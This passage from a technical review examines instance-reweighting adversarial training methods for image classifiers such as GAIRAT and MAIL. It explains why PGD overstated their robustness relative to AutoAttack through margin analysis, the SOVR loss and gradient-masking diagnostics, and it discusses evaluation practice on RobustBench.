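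One reason is that margins grow with the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the network's answers. The guarantee avoids this problem because the Lipschitz constants grow by the same factor. These constants are hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues substituted the size of each logit's gradient at the image and counted the images that failed the condition. Most of the importance-aware methods (their name for the group) failed on a higher share of images than standard adversarial training, and methods with a high share of failures on test images had low AutoAttack accuracy. The count is a lower bound on the number of images without a guarantee, since a gradient at one point can't exceed the Lipschitz constant, but an image without a guarantee may still be robust.

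The settings also matter, and GAIRAT here used the gentler weights with λ = 3. For MAIL, Kanai and colleagues list β as 0.5, whereas Wang and colleagues give −0.5 for MAIL-AT. This could be a different sign convention or a real difference in the weights. The margins were also measured under PGD, a weak attack on GAIRAT, so GAIRAT's worst-case margins must be smaller than the table shows.

Kanai and colleagues also plotted the probability margin, the measure MAIL uses. Softmax pushes this margin close to its maximum of 1 for most correctly classified images, which makes the easy and difficult groups much harder to tell apart.

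### The effect of a weight on cross-entropy

Cross-entropy trains a network by pushing the correct class's logit up and the others down. The gradient with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\ne y)$$

For a cat photograph with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss therefore pushes "cat" up with strength 0.335, "dog" down with 0.245 and "ship" down with 0.090. A weight of 3 triples all three strengths and keeps their proportions. A weight of 0.000045, which GAIRAT gives an image that survives all ten PGD steps, removes almost all pressure to keep "cat" ahead.

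Tripling the push does not triple the margin, because the push weakens as the margin grows. Kanai and colleagues work this out for a simple problem, in which one image's logits start at zero and move freely in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With K classes, weight w and training time t, their solution for the margin m can be rearranged to

$$e^{m}+(K-1)\,m=K\,w\,t+1$$

The weight only multiplies time, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as training three times as long. Once m is large, the exponential dominates and m is roughly log(Kwt), so doubling the weight adds only about 0.7 to the margin.

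The formula shows how lopsided the trade is. Take the batch of ten images used earlier to illustrate GAIRAT's weights, with two at κ = 0, two at κ = 5 and six at κ = 10. For ten classes and t = 1,000 (an arbitrary training time), the margins come out as follows:

| Image | Weight relative to equal weighting | Margin in the simple problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any image, equal weights | 1 | 9.20 |
| κ = 0 | 3.33 | 10.41 |
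| κ = 5 | 1.67 | 9.72 |
| κ = 10 | 0.00015 | 0.15 |

The favoured images gain at most 1.2, and the neglected ones lose 9. In a real network, the favoured images would probably gain even less, because all images share the network's parameters. An image near the boundary usually has a small margin because it resembles another class, and extra weight does not change the resemblance.

The neglected images don't lose their whole margin in practice, because an image regains its weight once PGD can break it. Because the weight doesn't return sooner, many images would end up with margins just large enough to survive the training attack, which matches the single peak near zero.

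MART and EWAT fit this account because neither can remove an image's cross-entropy loss. MART weights only its KL term, and EWAT multiplies the cross-entropy by 1 plus a weight, so no image's cross-entropy counts for less than it would without reweighting. EWAT's AutoAttack accuracy was within 0.3 points of standard adversarial training's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2.0 points higher on SVHN. However, its margins on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and Kanai and colleagues trained it with a different learning-rate schedule, which confounds the comparison.

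Fakorede and colleagues also set a minimum for their weight. They multiply a factor that falls as the network's confidence on the clean image rises by the KL divergence between its outputs on the clean and attacked images, then add a constant β, which is the minimum. They report better results than GAIRAT and MAIL under strong attacks, but their method differs from those two in more than the minimum weight.

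### The one-vs-the-rest loss

If a larger weight on cross-entropy barely raises the margin, a different loss might. Kanai and colleagues chose the one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR), which treats a ten-class problem as ten yes-or-no questions, such as "cat or not?" and "dog or not?":

$$\mathrm{OVR}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

The first part is small when the correct class's logit is well above zero, and each remaining part is small when a wrong class's logit is well below zero. Since log(1 + e^(−z)) equals −z + log(1 + e^z), the two losses can be written in the same form:

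$$\mathrm{OVR}=-z_y+\log\prod_k\big(1+e^{z_k}\big),\qquad \mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Multiplying out the product gives 1, plus the sum of all the e^(z_k), plus other positive terms, so OVR is always larger than cross-entropy. For the cat photograph, OVR is 2.13 and cross-entropy is 0.41. Kanai and colleagues found that OVR was about four times as large as cross-entropy on random logits for ten classes.

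The direction of the push also differs. OVR pushes "cat" up with strength 0.119, "dog" down with 0.731 and "ship" down with 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the downward pushes always add up to the upward one, and all of them fade as the correct class's probability nears 1. Under OVR, the push on each wrong class depends only on that class's logit, and it fades only when that logit is far below zero.

In the simple problem, the OVR margin satisfies

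$$\frac{m}{2}+e^{m/2}=w\,t+1$$

The exponent is now m/2 instead of m, so the margin eventually grows like 2 log(wt). These are the margins for ten classes:

| Weight × time | Cross-entropy | OVR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 6.85 | 9.14 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 9.20 | 13.80 | 1.50 |

Kanai and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 2 whatever weights the two losses have. The ratio approaches this limit slowly, and at any given time a large enough weight on cross-entropy can offset OVR's advantage. Cross-entropy with a weight of 10 reaches 9.20 at t = 100, slightly above OVR's 9.14 with a weight of 1. OVR also has no advantage at small margins, since the two equations imply that for ten classes the cross-entropy margin grows faster until it reaches about 2.8.

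The effect was larger in full training runs than in that calculation. At the last epoch, training entirely with OVR gave margins 1.87 times those from cross-entropy for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, 1.78 times for the Wide ResNet, 1.76 times on SVHN and 1.56 times on CIFAR-100.

Kanai and colleagues rejected training directly on the logit margin because it compares the true class only with the current runner-up, and an attacker may be able to raise another class's logit further. Unlike OVR, the logit margin also lacks the standard guarantee that minimising a classification loss on unlimited data yields the most accurate possible classifier.

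### The switching rule

SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest) uses OVR only on the images that need it. For each batch, the method:

1. Attacks every image with ordinary PGD.
2. Computes each attacked image's logit margin.
3. Puts the M per cent with the smallest margins into a set 𝕃 and the rest into a set 𝕊.
4. Applies cross-entropy to 𝕊, and OVR multiplied by λ to 𝕃.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOVR}}=\frac1N\Big[\sum_{\mathbb S}\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\sum_{\mathbb L}\mathrm{OVR}\Big]$$

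On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, M is 40 and λ is 0.4, so about 51 images in each batch of 128 get the OVR loss. The other images keep full cross-entropy, which is the main difference from GAIRAT. The only added computation is sorting the margins.

SOVR raised the average margin on CIFAR-10 from 3.66 to 4.34 with the 18-layer network and from 6.96 to 8.56 with the Wide ResNet. It hardly changed the averages on CIFAR-100 (2.41 to 2.44) and SVHN (7.55 to 7.59). Kanai and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the number of classes, because cross-entropy gives larger margins in the simple problem when there are more classes.

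### SOVR's accuracy and ablations

The next table gives SOVR's accuracy minus that of standard adversarial training, in percentage points averaged over three runs. PGD and C&W each take 100 steps, and SPSA uses no gradients.

| Dataset and network | PGD-100 | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | −1.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
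| SVHN, 18 layers | +0.1 | +4.8 | +5.0 | +2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, SOVR has the lowest PGD-100 accuracy of seven methods, at 50.9%, compared with 62.0% for GAIRAT. But under AutoAttack, SOVR has the highest accuracy in all four settings. Its gains under AutoAttack are modest but larger than the spread between runs, and Kanai and colleagues report that they are statistically significant.

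The results are closer against TRADES. Under AutoAttack, SOVR led on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points with the 18-layer network and 0.2 with the Wide ResNet. It led by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and trailed by 0.9 on SVHN. TSOVR, which replaces the clean-image cross-entropy in TRADES with SOVR, was 0.4 to 1.4 points more robust than TRADES and 0.2 to 2.2 points less accurate on clean images.

SOVR also improved stronger training recipes. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs, SOVR raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.0% to 56.0%. With a million generated training images, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 60.9%.

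Ablations on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network show that larger training margins don't guarantee robustness on new images. As M rises from 0 to 100, the average training margin keeps growing, but so does the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. AutoAttack accuracy peaks at M = 40. Applying OVR to every image gives larger margins than SOVR but worse test robustness, which Kanai and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the easy images. Raising λ has the same two effects.

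The chosen M gave the best AutoAttack accuracy in that ablation, so tuning may have slightly inflated the headline figure. However, Kanai and colleagues report that SOVR matched or beat standard adversarial training at every positive M and λ they tried.

### Gradient masking as an explanation for the PGD gap

Small margins should make a network easy to attack, yet PGD does badly against GAIRAT and MAIL. Hitaj and colleagues call the cause "subtle gradient masking", and Wang and colleagues suspected obfuscated gradients. These are the accuracies that Kanai and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 18 layers, in per cent:

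| Method | FGSM | PGD-100 | SPSA | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 57.6 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 63.1 | 62.0 | 47.4 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 57.8 | 55.0 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | 65.5 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 51.0 | 37.2 |

Part of this looks like gradient masking. SPSA lowers GAIRAT's accuracy 14.6 points further than PGD does, but it is 4.3 points weaker than PGD on standard adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues conclude from the SPSA results that importance-aware methods obfuscate gradients. Square Attack gave a much weaker sign of this for MAIL-AT. A hundred steps of PGD also lower GAIRAT's accuracy only 1.1 points further than the single step of FGSM does, compared with 5.1 points for standard adversarial training. This agrees with the 200-step result reported by Hitaj and colleagues.

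The success of C&W is hard to explain by gradient masking, since C&W follows the gradients of the same network. On GAIRAT, C&W is also 7.4 points stronger than SPSA, which is gradient-free and should have been the stronger attack if GAIRAT's gradients were useless.

SPSA may beat PGD only because it uses a better loss. It commonly targets the logit margin, although Kanai and colleagues do not name the loss among their settings. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) gave SPSA a different loss on three other defences, and its success rate rose by 10.9 to 17.4 points. Comparing a gradient-free attack with a gradient attack therefore isolates the quality of a network's gradients only if both use the same loss.

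The rounding errors that Yu and colleagues blame for many failures of cross-entropy attacks can't explain the gap either. They become severe only when p_y is close to 1, and at GAIRAT's average margin of 0.26, p_y is at most 0.56.

### A poorly aimed cross-entropy gradient

A better explanation, suggested by the earlier derivation of logit scaling, is that the pushes towards the nine wrong classes partly cancel, so PGD steps in a poor direction. This would explain why extra cross-entropy steps do little, C&W does much better, and scaling up GAIRAT's logits strengthens the attack.

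Kanai and colleagues attribute the PGD resistance of GAIRAT and MAIL to their cross-entropy gradients, which were the smallest of the methods they compared. A small gradient alone can't protect a network from PGD, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. But the largest logit gradient in these networks is larger than the cross-entropy gradient, as would happen if the wrong classes' contributions to the cross-entropy gradient cancelled. Testing this directly would mean measuring each wrong class's contribution in a GAIRAT network. That requires the gaps between the wrong classes' logits, and the published margins give only the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival.

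This account also links the inflated PGD score to the training weights. Near-zero weights leave most images with small logit gaps, and small gaps spread the attack's effort over many classes. Maximizing cross-entropy therefore works poorly as an attack on the network whose margins are easiest to overcome.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues describe a different failure, imbalanced gradients, which can also mislead margin-based attacks. The gradient of the C&W loss has two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong class's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. The gradients are imbalanced when one part dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. In their one-dimensional example, an attack starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. The part that lowers the correct class's logit dominates and pulls the attack towards 2, where the classifier is still right.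 The attack would reach an error at −2 if it followed only the other part.

To measure this, they take the input values on which the two parts disagree and group them by which part is stronger. They add up the absolute values of the net gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, totals of 12 and 3 give an imbalance ratio of 4.

Their margin decomposition (MD) attack avoids the problem by spending the first 20 of its 100 steps on one part of the margin, switching parts between restarts, and the other 80 on the full margin. For six of 17 defences, accuracy under MD was more than two percentage points lower than under the best other single attack. One of the six, Sensible adversarial training, had 60.61% accuracy under PGD and 39.91% under MD. That network showed none of the five symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

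Label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, is one cause they identify. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised PGD accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under MD stayed at about 44.6%. So a change to the training loss can raise PGD accuracy without making the network more robust.

GAIRAT and MAIL were not among the 17 defences, but the measurements of Kanai and colleagues can be used to test them indirectly. Imbalanced gradients should weaken C&W as well, leaving a large gap between robust accuracy under C&W and under AutoAttack. The gap is 2.3 points for GAIRAT and 2.5 for MAIL, close to the 2.0 for standard adversarial training. It is 13.8 points for MMA, one of the six defences that Ma and colleagues found susceptible. Imbalanced gradients therefore probably explain much of MMA's inflated score but little of GAIRAT's.

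Ma and colleagues' own C&W figures are less useful for this test. Their C&W attack left standard adversarial training with 51.49% accuracy, six points more than their PGD attack did, which suggests that it was a weak version. MDE, the ensemble they built around the MD attack, is a better check. In the results of Fakorede and colleagues, MAIL-AT is almost exactly as accurate under MDE as under AutoAttack, though the two figures probably come from different networks.

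MART is a milder case. Its imbalance ratio was higher than that of Sensible adversarial training, yet its robust accuracy under MD was 51.50%, more than 11 points higher. Ma and colleagues explain that the ratio describes the starting point of an attack and can fall as the attack proceeds, so it should not be used to measure robustness.

### Inflated PGD scores and lost robustness

Misleading gradients can make a network look more robust than it is, but they can't make it less robust, so they don't explain why GAIRAT does worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

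The next table separates the two effects for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with all figures in percentage points. The second column gives each method's PGD-100 accuracy minus that of standard adversarial training, and the last column gives the same difference under AutoAttack. The third column shows how much more PGD overstates AutoAttack accuracy for the method than for standard adversarial training.

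| Method | Apparent change under PGD-100 | Extra overstatement by PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | +9.5 | +19.8 | −10.3 |
| MAIL | +2.5 | +10.9 | −8.4 |
| MART | +1.5 | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| MMA | −0.9 | +9.9 | −10.8 |
| EWAT | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| SOVR | −1.6 | −3.0 | +1.4 |

Measured with AutoAttack, GAIRAT is 10.3 points less accurate than standard adversarial training, so its apparent gain of 9.5 points was overstated by 19.8 points. The loss persists under larger perturbations than the networks saw in training. At 16/255, GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.8%, compared with 13.6% for standard adversarial training.

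Kanai and colleagues attribute the real loss of robustness to the easy images, whose large margins disappear when training neglects them. They infer this from the histograms and the AutoAttack totals. A more direct test would find the test images that AutoAttack breaks only in the GAIRAT network and measure their margins in the network given standard adversarial training. If the explanation is right, many of these margins should be large.

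## Evaluation checks that expose the gap between PGD and AutoAttack

On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, PGD-100 overstated GAIRAT's robust accuracy relative to standard adversarial training by about 20 points. Several checks would have shown this when the method was new, and most require no more computation than the PGD runs in the GAIRAT paper.

### Changing the loss instead of adding steps

Zhang and colleagues tested GAIRAT with more PGD steps and with random restarts, but every run maximized cross-entropy. On a network where distant classes outweigh the nearest competing class in the gradient of that loss, extra steps only hold a colour value at the wrong edge of its permitted range, and restarts still maximize the same loss.

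Twenty steps on the C&W loss take a tenth of the computation of PGD+. The most informative figure is C&W accuracy minus PGD accuracy. In the MAIL paper's ResNet-18 results, it is +2.7 points for standard adversarial training and −15 for GAIRAT. The next table gives the same difference, in percentage points, for the results from Kanai and colleagues.

| Method | C&W minus PGD-100, MAIL paper | Relative to AT | C&W minus PGD-100, Kanai and colleagues | Relative to AT |
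|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | +2.7 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| GAIRAT | −15.0 | −17.7 | −22.0 | −19.5 |
| MAIL-AT | −6.4 | −9.1 | −12.9 | −10.4 |
| SOVR | not tested | – | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| MMA | not tested | – | −0.6 | +1.9 |

The two teams disagree on the sign of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack results for standard adversarial training, so no fixed threshold on the raw gap would work. Subtracting each team's gap for standard adversarial training brings their results for both GAIRAT and MAIL-AT to within two points of each other. An evaluator therefore has to run both attacks on a network trained without instance reweighting, using the same code.

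MMA passes this check despite its low accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Logit scale and calibration

A sweep over logit scales above and below 1, like the one by Hitaj and colleagues, takes as much compute as one PGD-100 run if it tries five scales with 20 steps each. It exposes the gap between PGD and AutoAttack for GAIRAT but probably misses it for MMA, since even T-MIFPE, which sets the scale for each image, did little better than plain cross-entropy on an MMA network.

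Checking a network's calibration takes little computation and hints at whether to scale its logits up or down. For *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) measured how well the probabilities of many robust CIFAR-10 networks match their actual accuracy. The average mismatch was 21% and the worst was 70%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. The temperature (the number that divides the logits) that most reduced this mismatch was below 1 for most robust networks, so their logits were too small. Only the ordinary network and the MMA network were overconfident.

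Finding this temperature requires only clean labelled images, not an attack. But a low value doesn't mean PGD is failing. Most adversarially trained networks are underconfident, yet in the Sapienza experiment PGD worked best at a scale of 1 on the network trained with standard adversarial training.

### The worst case for each image

Suppose PGD fools a network on images 1 to 5 of a set of ten, and C&W fools it on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so a table that reports the attacks separately shows a minimum of 50%. But the network classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%. Evaluators can compute this bound without running more attacks if they record which images each attack succeeds on.

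Kanai and colleagues add a column to their results for the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. In every row this was the accuracy under AutoAttack, which is already a worst case for each image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under AutoAttack next to the worst case for each image across the clean prediction, FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

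Taking the worst case over several attacks doesn't help if they all fail for the same reason. For example, the worst case over the GAIRAT paper's six PGD attacks of different lengths would still have made the model look robust.

### Attacks without gradients

Square Attack costs up to 5,000 queries per image, and its main use is as an alarm for the black-box symptom of gradient masking.

AutoAttack prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 of 10,000 test images. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one defence, published by Xiao and colleagues at ICLR 2020, on which Square Attack had been stronger than all the gradient-based attacks. The full ensemble left that defence with 18.50% accuracy, and Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one left it with only 7.40%.

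GAIRAT would probably not trigger this warning, because AutoAttack's margin-based attack already breaks it. Comparing a gradient-free attack with PGD alone does expose GAIRAT's weakness, as Kanai and colleagues showed using SPSA. This check can miss networks with imbalanced gradients, such as those trained with Sensible adversarial training.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Reweighted methods use instance weights only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary classifier with no special component for an attacker to get around. Adapting therefore mostly means finding a loss that suits the network's logits, as the logit-scaling attack did. Holtz and colleagues instead added the instance weights to the attack's loss, which made the attack slightly weaker.

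Adaptive attacks take research time more than computation. They have no standard recipe, and their success depends on the attacker's effort and skill. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. A successful adaptive attack is therefore strong evidence that a defence is not robust, while a failed attempt by the defence's own inventors is only weak evidence that it is.

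### How AutoAttack and RobustBench became the standard

AutoAttack was released in March 2020 and presented at ICML that year. Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate 49 published models, eight of which fell more than 30 points below their reported accuracy. RobustBench followed in October 2020, and its paper was published in the NeurIPS 2021 datasets and benchmarks track. An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from about the end of 2020, lists four defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but robust accuracy of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. One of these defences was published at ICCV 2019 and another at ICLR 2020.

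The full ensemble takes much more computation than PGD-20. Its two PGD-type attacks alone can take 1,000 gradient steps on one image. But the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. If the 100-step cross-entropy attack leaves 50% accuracy, the 900-step targeted attack runs on only half the images, so the two attacks average at most 550 steps per image.

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

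- They have non-zero gradients with respect to the image in general. Rounding the input, for example, gives zero gradients and defeats ordinary gradient attacks.
- They give the same output each time for the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and leaves robust accuracy without a single definition.
- They don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying, because computing gradients through one is very difficult or extremely expensive.

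GAIRAT meets all three, so its failure shows up only in the attack results. An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the organisers attack themselves. They may temporarily list a defence without its network, but they mark it as unverified. The perturbation bound on CIFAR-10 is fixed at 8/255, and the leaderboard shows which entries used extra training data. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any outside attack.

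### The current CIFAR-10 leaderboard

A 2024 WRN-94-16 network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is much larger than the networks in the GAIRAT experiments, and its training used 300 million additional synthetic images.

Croce and colleagues publish a list of 75 defences with the benchmark's software. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the top ten uses instance weighting. They rely on synthetic images, larger or redesigned networks, a different form of the KL term, changes made after training, or a mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier.

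Of the methods examined in earlier sections, GAIR-RST ranks 34th, about 14 points behind the leader, and MART ranks 53rd with 56.29%. Both trained with extra data. Neither plain GAIRAT nor MAIL is on the list. A 2024 method for filtering the training data ranks 37th with 58.09%. It may be the closest to instance weighting among the newer entries, since dropping an image is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

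Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on this CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all dated from 2018 to 2024. A reweighting scheme from 2025 or 2026 could have done well without appearing there.

### Later cases with the same pattern

TRADES can also appear more robust than it is. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing tool by one independent researcher, Li and colleagues showed at ICLR 2025 that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and KL coefficient. They proposed adding Gaussian noise during training as a remedy and the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC) as a diagnostic. Talluri's summaries need some caution, because he writes that Croce and Hein found overestimates above 10 points in most cases, when they found them in 13 of 49.

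FOSC measures how much an attack could still gain, judging by the gradient where it stopped:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(\tilde x)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\tilde x)\|_1-\langle \tilde x-x,\ \nabla_x L(\tilde x)\rangle$$

Suppose an image has two colour values, the bound is 8 and the final gradient is (3, −1). If the attack has moved the values by +8 and −8, FOSC is 8 × 4 − (24 + 8) = 0, because both values have moved as far as the bound allows in the direction that increases the loss. If it has moved both by −8, FOSC is 32 − (−24 + 8) = 48, and the attack stopped too early or went the wrong way. A large FOSC is therefore a reason to distrust the accuracy figure. A small FOSC is only weak evidence that the figure is reliable, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient rounds to zero or when the attack has fully converged on an unhelpful loss.

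*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 paper by Raina and colleagues on text classifiers, describes how badly miscalibrated probabilities, through the scale of the logits, can mask a network's gradients from an attack and make it appear more robust than it is. Adjusting the temperature before attacking tests for this and is equivalent to the logit sweep. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian cite the paper among the criticisms of training methods that encourage small logits, because the apparent robustness of these methods may come from gradient obfuscation.

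The third case involves undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using 40-by-50-pixel images. PGD, APGD and a related attack failed against its three convolutional networks because the gradients rounded to zero. The networks kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking.

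This failure has a different mechanism from GAIRAT's. A ballot classifier has only two classes, so PGD always pushes toward the single wrong class, and there are no distant classes to divert it. Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a DLR loss. The original DLR formula divides by a difference that involves the third-largest logit, which a two-class network doesn't have, so they modified it into what they describe as an untargeted version of the C&W loss. The same remedy therefore works both when the logits are too far apart and when they are too close together. Mahmood and colleagues note that an attack with a 5% success rate could change the outcome of some elections.

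### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack can also overstate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, alters a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 73.71 | 73.71 |
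| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1.57 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. Under APGD with BPDA, it scores 0.61 and 0.41 points below the network it started from. BPDA leaves the network unchanged when running it, but replaces the step that is hard to differentiate with a smoother function when computing gradients. GAIRAT's much larger gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack in the same way. Bunzel has already repeated the error, calling the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

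For ordinary networks, other attacks barely improve on AutoAttack. On the original CIFAR-100 network in the table, the MALT attack broke one more of the 10,000 test images than AutoAttack did. For the three best CIFAR-10 networks in the RobustBench paper, adding a stronger targeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. However, Talluri reports that the margin decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, but doesn't say by how much.

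*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the bound of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even a simple detector spots AutoAttack's changes almost perfectly. It also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The detection result matters for anyone who deploys a classifier with a detector, but it doesn't affect a comparison between GAIRAT and standard adversarial training, because neither network has a detector.

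A single accuracy figure also does not show which images a network fails on. Croce and colleagues found that MART's robust accuracy varies noticeably more between classes than that of other methods with similar overall robustness. They also caution that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker need not stay within the perturbation bound.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 evaluate new methods

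Luo and colleagues call AutoAttack the default benchmark for defences, and recent papers on training methods generally report it, though they differ in how much of it they run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, on the grounds that it poses little threat to the networks tested, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. With 2,500 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about one point, although comparing all methods on the same images reduces the error in the differences between them.

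Repeated training runs have become more common. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack accuracy as a mean over three seeds and at several perturbation sizes. At 8/255, the usual bound, the fast training method FreeAT reaches 40.23%, about seven points below ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, FreeAT falls to zero while ten-step PGD training still reaches 22.29%, a difference that testing only at 8/255 would have missed.

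*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which studies how fast adversarial training can suddenly lose its robustness, is more thorough in some respects. It runs the full AutoAttack and one other attack on the whole test set. Four training runs averaged 50.45% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two APGD attacks had missed, which the paper treats as consistent with the absence of gradient masking. That is a fair reading, but the check compares attacks within AutoAttack and would not reveal a gap between cross-entropy and margin-based attacks.

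The paper takes the competing methods' results from a benchmark instead of retraining the methods, and it follows the benchmark's protocol exactly. The shared protocol matters because AutoAttack figures for standard adversarial training on ResNet-18 differ by more than three points between papers.

It also still picks its checkpoint by accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, which for a method like GAIRAT would introduce the selection bias seen with FAT. Using ten steps on the C&W loss instead would take the same amount of computation and avoid that particular bias.
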